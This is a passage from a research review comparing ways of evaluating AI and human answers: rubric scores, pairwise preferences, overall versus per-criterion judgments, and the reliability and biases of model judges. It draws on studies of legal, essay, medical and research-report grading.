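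Rewording the instructions didn't make the judges usefully better at finding omissions. Having them list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better, because it replaced an open question about what was missing with specific checks. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A judge of honesty would also have to decide whether each omission was misleading.

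### A checklist for warmth

Tone is harder to split because its parts don't add up to the whole in the same way. A checklist for the answers to the dog owner might have four items:

| Item | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges her fear | An answer that ignores it | A stock phrase, such as "I understand your concern" |
| Doesn't blame her | "You should have kept the grapes out of reach" | A reproach that is only implied |
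| Offers reassurance | A bare list of dangers | Reassurance that is false |
| Asks about the dog | A lecture that takes no interest in him | A question that delays the call to the vet |

An answer could pass all four items and still read like a form letter. Many frightened owners would find this answer kind, even though it acknowledges no emotion and asks nothing: "Call the vet now. You've caught this early, and that gives him a good chance." A checklist also rewards each extra expression of sympathy, although too much can seem insincere.

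Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence on how much precise wording helps. Their experts agreed weakly on whether a reply communicated understanding, with a kappa of only 0.29. In another set of conversations, the kappa was 0.43 when the experts rated whether the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding. The conversations and rating scales also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement. The second question is narrower too, because someone can paraphrase a problem accurately without making the other person feel understood.

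Adding items to a rubric doesn't necessarily add information. One framework in the study has nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, the experts' ratings on the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in their ratings. Averaging such similar ratings does little to cancel errors. A warmth checklist is probably more useful for catching cold or rude answers than for choosing between two kind ones.

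### Rewriting the criteria

A written rubric can greatly increase agreement on a vague criterion. Fox and colleagues wanted to grade how much each possible error in a clinical note would matter. Without a rubric, two successive models from the same family agreed on 66% of 171 items, but the kappa was only 0.18. Of the 52 items that one model graded "supporting", the middle grade, the other graded 37 "critical".

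Their rubric replaced the general question of how important an error is with a series of narrower questions. An error is critical if it might change what the next clinician does, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. Otherwise, it is supporting if it materially weakens the record and peripheral if it doesn't. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one.

With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. The judges and items had changed along with the rubric, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the rubric. But when Fox and colleagues used the rubric with the original, harder way of matching items, kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades gave the same grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

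The rubric also changed what the grades meant. One model family rated 64% of 472 items critical with the rubric and 51% without it. The rubric gives rapport as an example of a peripheral item, which makes sense for a medical record. If judges used the same rubric to grade the answers to the dog owner, they would agree that ignoring her fear hardly mattered, because the rubric classes rapport as peripheral.

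*Agreement Without Alignment* tested the effect of rewriting a rubric without consulting human judgments. Five model judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied the original criteria, and an editor model rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The experiment used news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and casual dialogue.

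On the summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other clauses as a control had almost no effect, so the judges' disagreements were a correct guide to which clauses they found unclear. But agreement with human experts' rankings barely changed (change in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). It was slightly higher after the control rewrites than after the rewrites of contested clauses, though that difference could be due to chance.

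This is likely because an ambiguous clause has several reasonable readings, and the editor could not know which one the human experts had used. Judges' disagreements can identify a clause that needs work, but someone has to ask people what it should mean.

On the other two datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. HealthBench is a weak test of the rewriting because the editor changed only five of 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the items.

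Some unclear wording can be fixed without consulting anyone. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then marked the criterion as met. Stating the criterion positively, as "asks the user for more information", and subtracting a point when it is met would probably prevent this mistake.

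### Trade-offs the rubric leaves open

Even perfectly clear criteria don't determine a winner when each answer is better on some of them. Pan and colleagues tested how judges handle this by giving six open-weight models the correct verdict on every criterion, so the models had no text to assess. The researchers told the models to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted, and not to count which answer won more criteria.

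All six models were right every time the criteria didn't conflict. When the criteria did conflict, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Some of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places, but all 577 that stayed the same favored the answer that won more criteria, even though the instructions banned deciding that way.

Models that reason before answering did this in only two of 9,720 judgments. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers and had an explicit rule, it did not name a winner in any of 400 conflicts. Without a rule, it named one in 176 of them, usually without stating the trade-off. The required output format changed along with the rule, but the difference is large enough to suggest that capable judges will follow a trade-off rule when given one. For the dog owner, the rule could be that warmth never makes up for dangerous advice.

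A rule for combining verdicts can't help if judges disagree about the verdicts. Pan and colleagues used each MultiPref annotator's own ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness to predict that the annotator would prefer any answer that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This prediction was wrong for only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but the error rate was 28.8% when the researchers instead used the average ratings of the other three annotators.

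Different weights can't explain that increase, because every prediction involved an answer that won without any trade-off between criteria. The annotators must have rated the answers differently on the criteria themselves. The 0.6% may be too low, though, since an annotator who already prefers one answer may rate it higher on every criterion.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges picked different overall winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any verdict that changed with the order of the answers. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated the same plan more specific, and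 all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight rated the other plan more insightful.

Each judge also seemed to weight the attributes consistently. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted toward each judge's overall choices. When they repeated the estimate on separate halves of the data, a judge's weights were nearly the same (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). The correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

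The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the 85.9% average covers many attributes that mostly describe what an answer is like. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer had the more correct final result only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. MultiPref's helpfulness and truthfulness are closer to those two attributes than to specificity. Judges can therefore agree about what an answer is like but disagree about how good it is and what matters most. Correctness and accuracy are fairly objective, so missing knowledge is a more natural explanation than taste for disagreements about them.

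Seven people also agreed more often on attribute comparisons (92.8%) than on overall choices (57.6%) when they judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. But Cao and colleagues had picked the pairs and only two or three attributes for each, so the result is weak evidence of how common this pattern is.

Evaluators can set weights directly, which makes them easier to change than tastes. Cao and colleagues left the judges' attribute verdicts alone and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmarks. Average agreement with labels not used for fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For three of four judges, fitting weights worked better than listing the six most important attributes in the prompt and leaving the judge to combine them. With the same six attributes, Qwen3.5-9B's agreement rose from 66.7% to 68.1% with the prompt and to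 70.9% with fitted weights.

No single set of weights was right for every dataset. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so someone still has to decide whose preferences the weights should reflect. Even with fitted weights, the judges disagreed with the labels 28% of the time.

### Dropping criteria that judges can't apply

If rewriting a criterion doesn't help, an evaluator can remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the judges give the same verdict. If they are unanimous on a of n answers, the score is

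(a + 1) / (n + 2).

A criterion scores 0.83 if the judges are unanimous on nine of ten answers and 0.75 if they are unanimous on eight, so a cutoff of 0.80 would keep only the first criterion. The method needs at least three judges, because with two the score only shows how often they agreed.

On a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and people from 0.60 to 0.74. The higher figure covers only the criteria that the filter kept. The filter removed some criteria that the judges applied badly, but it did not make the judges better at applying any criterion. The result therefore doesn't contradict *Agreement Without Alignment*, even though both methods use only disagreement among models and this one brought the verdicts closer to people's.

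The filter also did a poor job of identifying those criteria. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score correlated at only 0.13 with how well the judges agreed with people on it. The judges passed 56% to 63% of items, while people passed 47%, and a filter based on agreement among judges can't detect this shared leniency.

Filtering can also remove much of a rubric. On two sets of financial tasks, the 0.80 cutoff eliminated 54% and 58% of the criteria. In the dog owner's rubric, it might keep the poison warning but remove warmth, because judges disagree about what is warm. The remaining scores would be more consistent, but they would no longer measure whether an answer was likely to comfort her.

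## Rubric scores against pairwise preferences on the same work

A fair comparison of the two formats requires people to judge the same work both ways, and a standard of quality that is independent of both. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *JudgmentBench* with 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a credit agreement or drafting questions for potential jurors. The tasks and their rubrics came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey created in 2024 to resemble the work of large law firms.

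Yang and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the answers by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. Each answer had the same target level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

The judges were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one answer at each level. The attorney then either scored all three with the task's rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Attorneys alternated formats between tasks and never used both on the same one. Together they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

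| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pairwise preferences did better than rubric scores on both measures and took less than half the time. Differences in leniency between attorneys can't explain this result. Everyone who used a task's rubric scored all three of its answers, so a harsh attorney lowered the average for every level equally.

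### Why the two measures differ so much

The rank correlation of 0.908 looks much stronger than the 66.9% win rate because it is based on pooled judgments. The win rate checks each judgment separately. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the attorneys' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels, using a Bradley–Terry model for the preferences and averages for the rubric scores.

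With three levels and no ties, a task's correlation can take only four values. It is 1 for the intended order and 0.5 if two neighboring levels swap places. It is −0.5 if the best or worst level ends up at the wrong end while the other two stay in order, and −1 for a complete reversal. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is only slightly better than chance.

Each task had about 17 preferences for each pair of levels. Suppose that each preference is independent and has a 0.669 chance of being right. The chance that at least nine of the 17 are right is

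P = Σₖ₌₉¹⁷ C(17, k) × 0.669ᵏ × 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.93.

If each judgment has a 54.2% chance of being right, the majority is right about 64% of the time. Pooling the judgments therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to nearly 30.

This is only an illustration, but the actual preferences closely matched its assumptions. Two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time should agree in 0.669² + 0.331² ≈ 56% of cases, and two attorneys who compared the same levels agreed in 55%. The pooled preferences put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, close to the predicted 93%.

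The pooled rubric scores reached 57%, below the predicted 64%. The shortfall could be due to chance, since there were only 30 tasks, or to averaging scores rather than taking a majority vote. The rubrics may also have measured something other than the intended order, which pooling can't correct.

The pooled result is more relevant to someone ranking chatbots from thousands of judgments, but a law firm that asks one attorney to choose between two drafts should expect something closer to 67%.

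### How much of the advantage was length?

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and the intended better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore have chosen the intended one far more often than the attorneys did.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

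To estimate the effect of length, the study uses a simple model:

before = 50% + Q + L, after = 50% + Q − L.

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, roughly 44% to 94%.

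The model assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that the rewriting changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful because a longer rewrite may contain more useful analysis, in which case some of L reflects better legal work rather than a bias toward long answers.

If the model is right, attorneys would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time when both answers were the same length. That is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures cover different pairs. Longer answers can also score higher on rubrics because they have more chances to mention a required point. Nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the formats would remain if length were equal.

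Length may also help explain the speed of the comparisons. In half of the original pairs, the two answers differed by about 600 words or more, which would take over two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes. Attorneys saw each answer in two pairs, so they didn't need to read everything again each time, but many probably skimmed.

### What the rubrics could detect

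The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria, most of which did not separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one scored higher in only 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so the ties weren't due to nearly every answer getting full marks.

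The rubrics were not designed to detect this manipulation. Their criteria describe what an answer to each task should contain, and two years after they were written, another team varied qualities such as depth and nuance. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched at least one of the six manipulated qualities, but most of the matching criteria concerned completeness. A rubric with criteria for depth and nuance might have detected the manipulation better. A tie can also be correct, since an "intermediate" answer may contain everything the client asked for.

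The standard of quality may itself favor pairwise preferences, because the quality levels partly reflect what a judge prefers when reading answers side by side. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the method of creating the levels. GPT-5.4 then checked the levels by comparing answers in pairs, and it picked the intended better answer 69% of the time for excellent against good and 67% of the time for good against intermediate.

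Yang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their result, that attorneys recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. If so, the most experienced attorneys should have gained the most from comparing answers, but those with at least 20 years' experience gained the least. They chose the intended better answer 55.7% of the time with preferences and 50.6% with rubrics. This is weak evidence because the group had only seven attorneys, and its smaller gain would also fit veterans being less impressed by long answers.

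In the first set of answers, all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real brief might be deep but imprecise. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4 judged answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and pairwise preferences still did better than rubric scores, at 58% against 45%. No attorneys judged these mixed answers.

*JudgmentBench* also can't show whether the attorneys did better with preferences because they read the answers side by side or because they gave an overall verdict, since the preferences combined the two. They might have done just as well by giving each answer a single mark out of ten, or by comparing answers criterion by criterion.

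### Model judges and penalty points

Eight language models judged the same tasks, and all recovered the intended order better with preferences than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest win rate with preferences, at 89.0%, compared with 46.5% with rubrics. Its preference score is far above the attorneys' 66.9%, but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge of legal work, because word count alone would have scored 99.3%.

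For GPT-5.4 the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%, so its rubric scores were worse than guessing. The reason was the rubrics' penalties for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material:

| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more, perhaps because they were longer and gave the judge more to object to. GPT-5.4's pooled scores put 37% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, but 71% when Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions. Its pooled preferences also put 71% in the intended order, so for this judge the deductions account for the whole gap between the formats after pooling.

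Dropping the penalties would be a bad general remedy, because an invented court case can ruin an otherwise good memo. It also improved the attorneys' pooled scores only from 57% to 60%, so their difficulty with the rubrics must have had another cause.

### Evidence from law exams

In *SoK*, an October 2026 review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers. Nagl objects that nobody had validated the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* against graded answers. Nagl also argues that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and that rubrics capture these differences well.

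Nagl also objects that a student's place in a ranking can change when different classmates take the exam, and that a bare preference gives the student no feedback or reasons. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Nagl works on rubric-based judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review in their favor.

The review also describes a study in which comparing scripts in pairs did no better than scoring them individually with the same rubric. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 when it had a bare prompt.

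This fits the possibility that side-by-side reading mattered less in *JudgmentBench* than the other differences between its formats. But the exam study used the professor's own grade as the standard, which probably favored the professor's rubric.

### Ties and mistakes

Scores can fail to match the intended order by ranking the worse answer higher or by giving both answers the same number. *PersEvalBench* (2026) reports these two failures separately. It tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Five model judges evaluated 403 pairs, each with one appropriate answer and one that used the user's history badly.

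| | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% |
| Picking the better of two | 89.0% | not allowed | 11.0% |

Most of the gap between pairwise comparison and scoring comes from counting tied scores as failures. When the two scores differed, they ranked the pair correctly 98% of the time, and settling ties by coin flip would raise scoring's accuracy to 81%. Because the scores tied more often than they ranked a pair wrongly, it might make sense to score every answer and compare only those that tie. The tied pairs are probably the hardest, however, so the comparisons might be less accurate on them than on the rest.

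Scores can also closely match a ranking based on people's pairwise comparisons. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores from the older model Qwen-2.5-72B had a rank correlation of 0.91 with a Bradley–Terry scale built from those comparisons, while direct scores from human experts had a correlation of 0.85.

An older study suggests that judging each answer alone can help a model compare them. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of prompting models to choose between two answers. The best method on average across 25 open models from 2024 or earlier had the model analyze each answer separately before comparing them. That method ranked only seventh when each method was used with the model that suited it best.

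### Rankings and rare disasters

Developers often want to rank whole systems rather than assess single answers. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared two ways of doing this: averaging each system's scores over many items, and counting which system did better on each item, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins. They made every comparison with automatic measures such as edit distance, not human or model judges, so the study isolates the effect of replacing numerical scores with wins and losses.

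Levtsov and Ustalov took rewritten texts from six systems, added long random strings to 5% of each system's outputs, and ranked the damaged versions alongside the originals. For one system, MICE, the average edit distance from the reference texts rose from 230 to 384, worse than that of any undamaged system. Its Bradley–Terry strength fell only from 0.093 to 0.077, which still put it ahead of three of the undamaged systems. In a pairwise comparison, a system loses one comparison whether its output is disastrous or only slightly worse than its rival's.

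Levtsov and Ustalov describe this as an advantage of comparisons, because averages can underrate a strong system that makes rare but large errors. Whether it is an advantage depends on the errors. A chatbot that comforts 95 of 100 dog owners slightly better than its rival, but tells the other five that grapes are safe for dogs, would win 95% of the comparisons even though grapes can poison dogs.

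Comparisons were also weak where many items tied. In a test of toxic-comment classifiers, 88% of comparisons tied once each system had to answer yes or no. The study concludes that average scores work better when quality is easy to define, and that comparisons suit tasks such as text generation, where it isn't. This resembles the rule of thumb, but all three datasets were older, and automatic measures can't fully test the conclusion about hard-to-define quality.

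### Changing the criterion

Two recent studies come closer to testing the rule because each compares the formats on several criteria. In the first, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist scored the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5, then, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs.

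Zhao and colleagues inferred preferences from each specialist's scores and compared them with the specialist's actual preferences, as Benton and Gallacher did with exam marks. The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings directly, with a kappa of 0.37 against 0.31 for the inferred preferences. Inferring preferences from each specialist's own scores already removes differences in leniency, so seeing two paintings together seems to have improved agreement in some other way. The coarse five-point scale may explain part of the difference, and so may the specialists' familiarity with the paintings by the time they compared them.

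Comparing works instead of scoring them increased agreement between judges most on the vaguest criteria. Kendall's W measures how well several judges' rankings match (1 is a perfect match). W rose by 0.28 for overall quality and 0.26 for artistic conception, but by 0.21 for composition, 0.19 for brush technique and 0.18 for coloration. This order fits the rule of thumb. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because they average 0.22 here but 0.10 in the study's main analysis, which calculates W differently. All five criteria are matters of taste to some degree, so the study doesn't show what happens on an objective one.

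The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the scores took about seven. If the specialists' errors were independent, nine per category giving scores would produce a ranking about as reliable as five making comparisons, according to the averaging formula for several markers. Scoring by nine would take about 13 hours in total. Even on artistic judgments, hiring more people to give scores could have produced a reliable ranking in fewer hours of work.

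The second study, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), evaluates long research reports written by AI systems and includes a more objective criterion. The researchers made a better, a worse and an equally good version of each of 40 reports, and people confirmed that the changes had worked. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash then judged the reports under two systems. One used pairwise comparison for reasoning, synthesis, nearly all the readability criteria and about a quarter of the evidence criteria. The other replaced every comparison with a separate score from 1 to 5.

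The table shows how often each system correctly classified a new version as better, worse or the same on the criterion the researchers targeted. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Criterion | Cases | With comparisons | Scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 25 | 84% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 56 | 57% | 48% |
| Synthesis of findings | 22 | 36% | 32% |
| Evidence | 18 | 44% | 50% |

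Pairwise comparison helped a great deal with readability and not at all with evidence, as the rule predicts. But the two formats differed by only one case on evidence, and by only one on synthesis, which is surely as subjective as reasoning. So most of the support for the rule comes from 25 judgments of readability.

Pooling many judgments may explain part of even that result. The system that used comparisons judged each report against six others, in both orders, while the other system gave each report one score per criterion. Wu and colleagues could have averaged a dozen scores per criterion to make the effort more equal. They also chose each system's cutoff for "the same" using the same cases they tested it on, so the figures in both columns are probably somewhat too high.

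## One overall judgment against separate criteria

*JudgmentBench* left open whether one overall verdict works better than a separate one for each criterion. Other studies come closer to isolating that choice. In most of them, judges score one answer at a time, and the researchers vary whether the judges give one overall score or a score for each criterion.

### Essays and instructions

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models score school essays and chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. One group of human raters had already given the essays overall scores, and another had scored four or five traits, such as organization and word choice. For 250 chatbot answers, three experts had given overall scores from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction.

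The table shows how closely each model's ranking matched people's ranking in the same format, measured by Kendall's tau. Every prompt included three scored examples, and the models judged each criterion in a separate call.

| | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, separate | Llama 3.1 70B, overall | Llama 3.1 70B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.39 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.57 | 0.49–0.55 |
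| Essays about a text, first topic | 0.69 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Essays about a text, second topic | 0.64 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o matched people better on all five traits than on overall quality. Huynh and colleagues suggest this was because the overall rubric for those essays combined many complicated decisions, and splitting them made each one easier. The overall rubrics for the other two topics were simpler, and splitting them helped little. But with the same complicated rubric, Llama did worse on all five traits than on overall quality, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle complicated rubrics better.

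The essay results probably understate the value of separate criteria, because each figure describes a single trait. An evaluator would normally add up the trait scores, which cancels some of the errors unless these are strongly correlated. The instruction-following row combines the verdicts by taking the share of "yes" answers, and there the overall score did better with both models. But the overall score wasn't clearly the better measure, because the experts' own overall scores and checklist results had a tau of only a little over 0.5.

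*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) also found better agreement on overall scores than on separate traits. It tested five open models, and the best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted kappa with human raters of 0.60 for overall quality. For separate traits, its kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.57 in one dataset and from 0.39 to 0.46 in another. But the overall scores came from a third dataset with different students and raters, so the format may not be the cause of the difference.

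Among the traits, agreement was highest for cohesion and lowest for grammar, even though grammar has much clearer rules. This is further evidence against the idea that judges agree more on objective criteria. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored grammar an average of 1.04 points lower than people did. Its average absolute error was 1.06, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive grammatical mistakes when the meaning is clear.

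An evaluator can correct for a harsh judge by adding the average shortfall back to its scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried this with 12 model judges and 977 Brazilian exam essays scored out of 1,000. Using 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's harshness reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

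### Two essays, three verdicts

An evaluator who collects separate scores needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can decide the winner. Suppose two essays receive these scores out of 5:

| | Ideas | Organization | Word choice | Fluency | Conventions | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Essay B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Essay A wins if the evaluator adds up the scores, and essay B wins if the evaluator compares only each essay's lowest score. Under a third rule, Pareto dominance, neither wins, because an essay must score at least as high as the other on every criterion and higher on at least one. If another judge gave essay A a 3 for conventions, A would win under this rule too, so a one-point disagreement on one criterion can determine whether there is a winner.

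Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance to check whether separate essay scores implied the same ranking as overall scores. This avoided inventing weights, which they wanted to do because the two rubrics covered different qualities. For one topic, the overall rubric told raters to ignore conventions, which the separate rubric scored.

They conclude that such a cautious rule tends to reduce agreement, although they never tried another rule on the same essay scores. A simple calculation supports this. If five criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, one essay would beat the other on all five in only 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of pairs, and the rest would have no winner.

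When the scores for different criteria rise and fall together, the rule produces a winner much more often. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's overall and separate scores agreed more closely (tau of 0.76 to 0.84) than people's did (0.59 to 0.68). A judge whose overall impression influenced every trait score would look very consistent on this test. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it gave both kinds of score, while different people gave the two kinds of human score.

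### What to split

A judge can split a judgment by listing either what the answer contains or what it should contain. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two methods. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by the reference. A correct but incomplete candidate counted as partly supported.

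Zhang tested four prompts. The first had the judge list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. The second had it list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered them. The third required both lists. The fourth provided a rubric and required one overall verdict without any list. The table shows accuracy on 400 candidate answers to ambiguous questions from the ASQA dataset.

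| Judge | List of candidate's claims | Overall verdict | List of reference's claims | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Judges were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate when they listed the candidate's claims than when they gave an overall verdict, but 12 to 21 points more accurate when they listed the reference's claims. Half of the candidate answers were complete, so a judge that called every answer supported would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 did little better than that when it listed the candidate's claims, because it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers.

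For example, one candidate in the dataset gives December 6, 1865, as the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. It omits the date when Congress passed the amendment, which the reference includes. A judge that lists the candidate's claims can confirm the ratification date without detecting the omission, whereas a judge that lists the reference's claims finds that the passage date is missing. Fox and colleagues' judges also had difficulty detecting facts missing from medical notes.

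Whether the omission matters depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Zhang labeled 60 of the candidates and marked this one as supported because what it said was true. GPT-4.1 matched the dataset's strict labels on 56 of the 60 when it listed the reference's claims and on 49 when it listed the candidate's. It matched Zhang's more lenient labels on 51 and 54, respectively. These are one person's labels and the differences are small, but they show that changing what the label means can reverse the ranking of two methods.

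The large advantage of listing the reference's claims is also partly due to how Zhang made the test. The incomplete candidates contained only the first half of the reference's answers, and missing answers are almost exactly what that method checks for. When Zhang used answers that other models had written freely, the method accepted only 16% to 38% of the supposedly complete ones. Some of them were incomplete, but the method was probably also too strict.

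On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, the bad candidate answers were common misconceptions. Listing a candidate's claims was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate on this set than giving an overall verdict. The falsehood is in the answer itself, so checking each claim can find it.

Most rubrics resemble a list of the reference's claims, since someone writes down in advance what a good answer should contain. They can catch a missing instruction to call the vet, but not an unexpected suggestion to feed the dog salt. To catch both kinds of mistake, an evaluator needs to check the response's claims as well as the reference's. Asking for both lists in a single prompt did worse on ASQA than listing the reference's claims alone. Two separate prompts might work better, but Zhang didn't test this.

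### Whole rubrics and split rubrics

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, an American research organization, tested several ways of using a rubric. In the simplest, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. On two of the four sets of tasks, the researchers compared this with using a rubric that OpenAI's o4-mini had split into weighted criteria. On the other two, they compared it with having the judge answer yes or no for one item at a time and adding up the results. The table shows the range of average errors across five models, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

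| Task | Whole rubric | Split rubric | How the rubric was split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 12–14% | 14–18% | Criteria written by o4-mini |
| Whether a model complied with a harmful request | 10–15% | 20–39% | Criteria written by o4-mini |
| Biology questions | 12–26% | 14–16% | One item at a time |
| Ordering DNA online | 4–11% | 8–13% | One item at a time |

The whole rubric did at least slightly better with every model, except on the biology questions. On the essays, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.4 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The gap was much larger on harmful requests, possibly because of how the correct score was calculated. It was the sum of three people's yes-or-no verdicts on whether the model complied. If all three said it had refused, the correct score was zero, but a weighted average of nine smaller criteria could easily be above zero.

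RAND's headline result, that whole rubrics reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing them with weaker grading models, not with split rubrics. The experiment also provides little evidence about criteria that experts have written and weighted carefully. Dev and colleagues set the weights using artificial answers from GPT-4.1, and suspect that the resulting rubrics fitted those answers too closely to work well on real ones.

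### Do judges score the criteria separately?

A judge can score five criteria without judging each one separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. Four model judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation between criteria was above 0.93 for most pairs.

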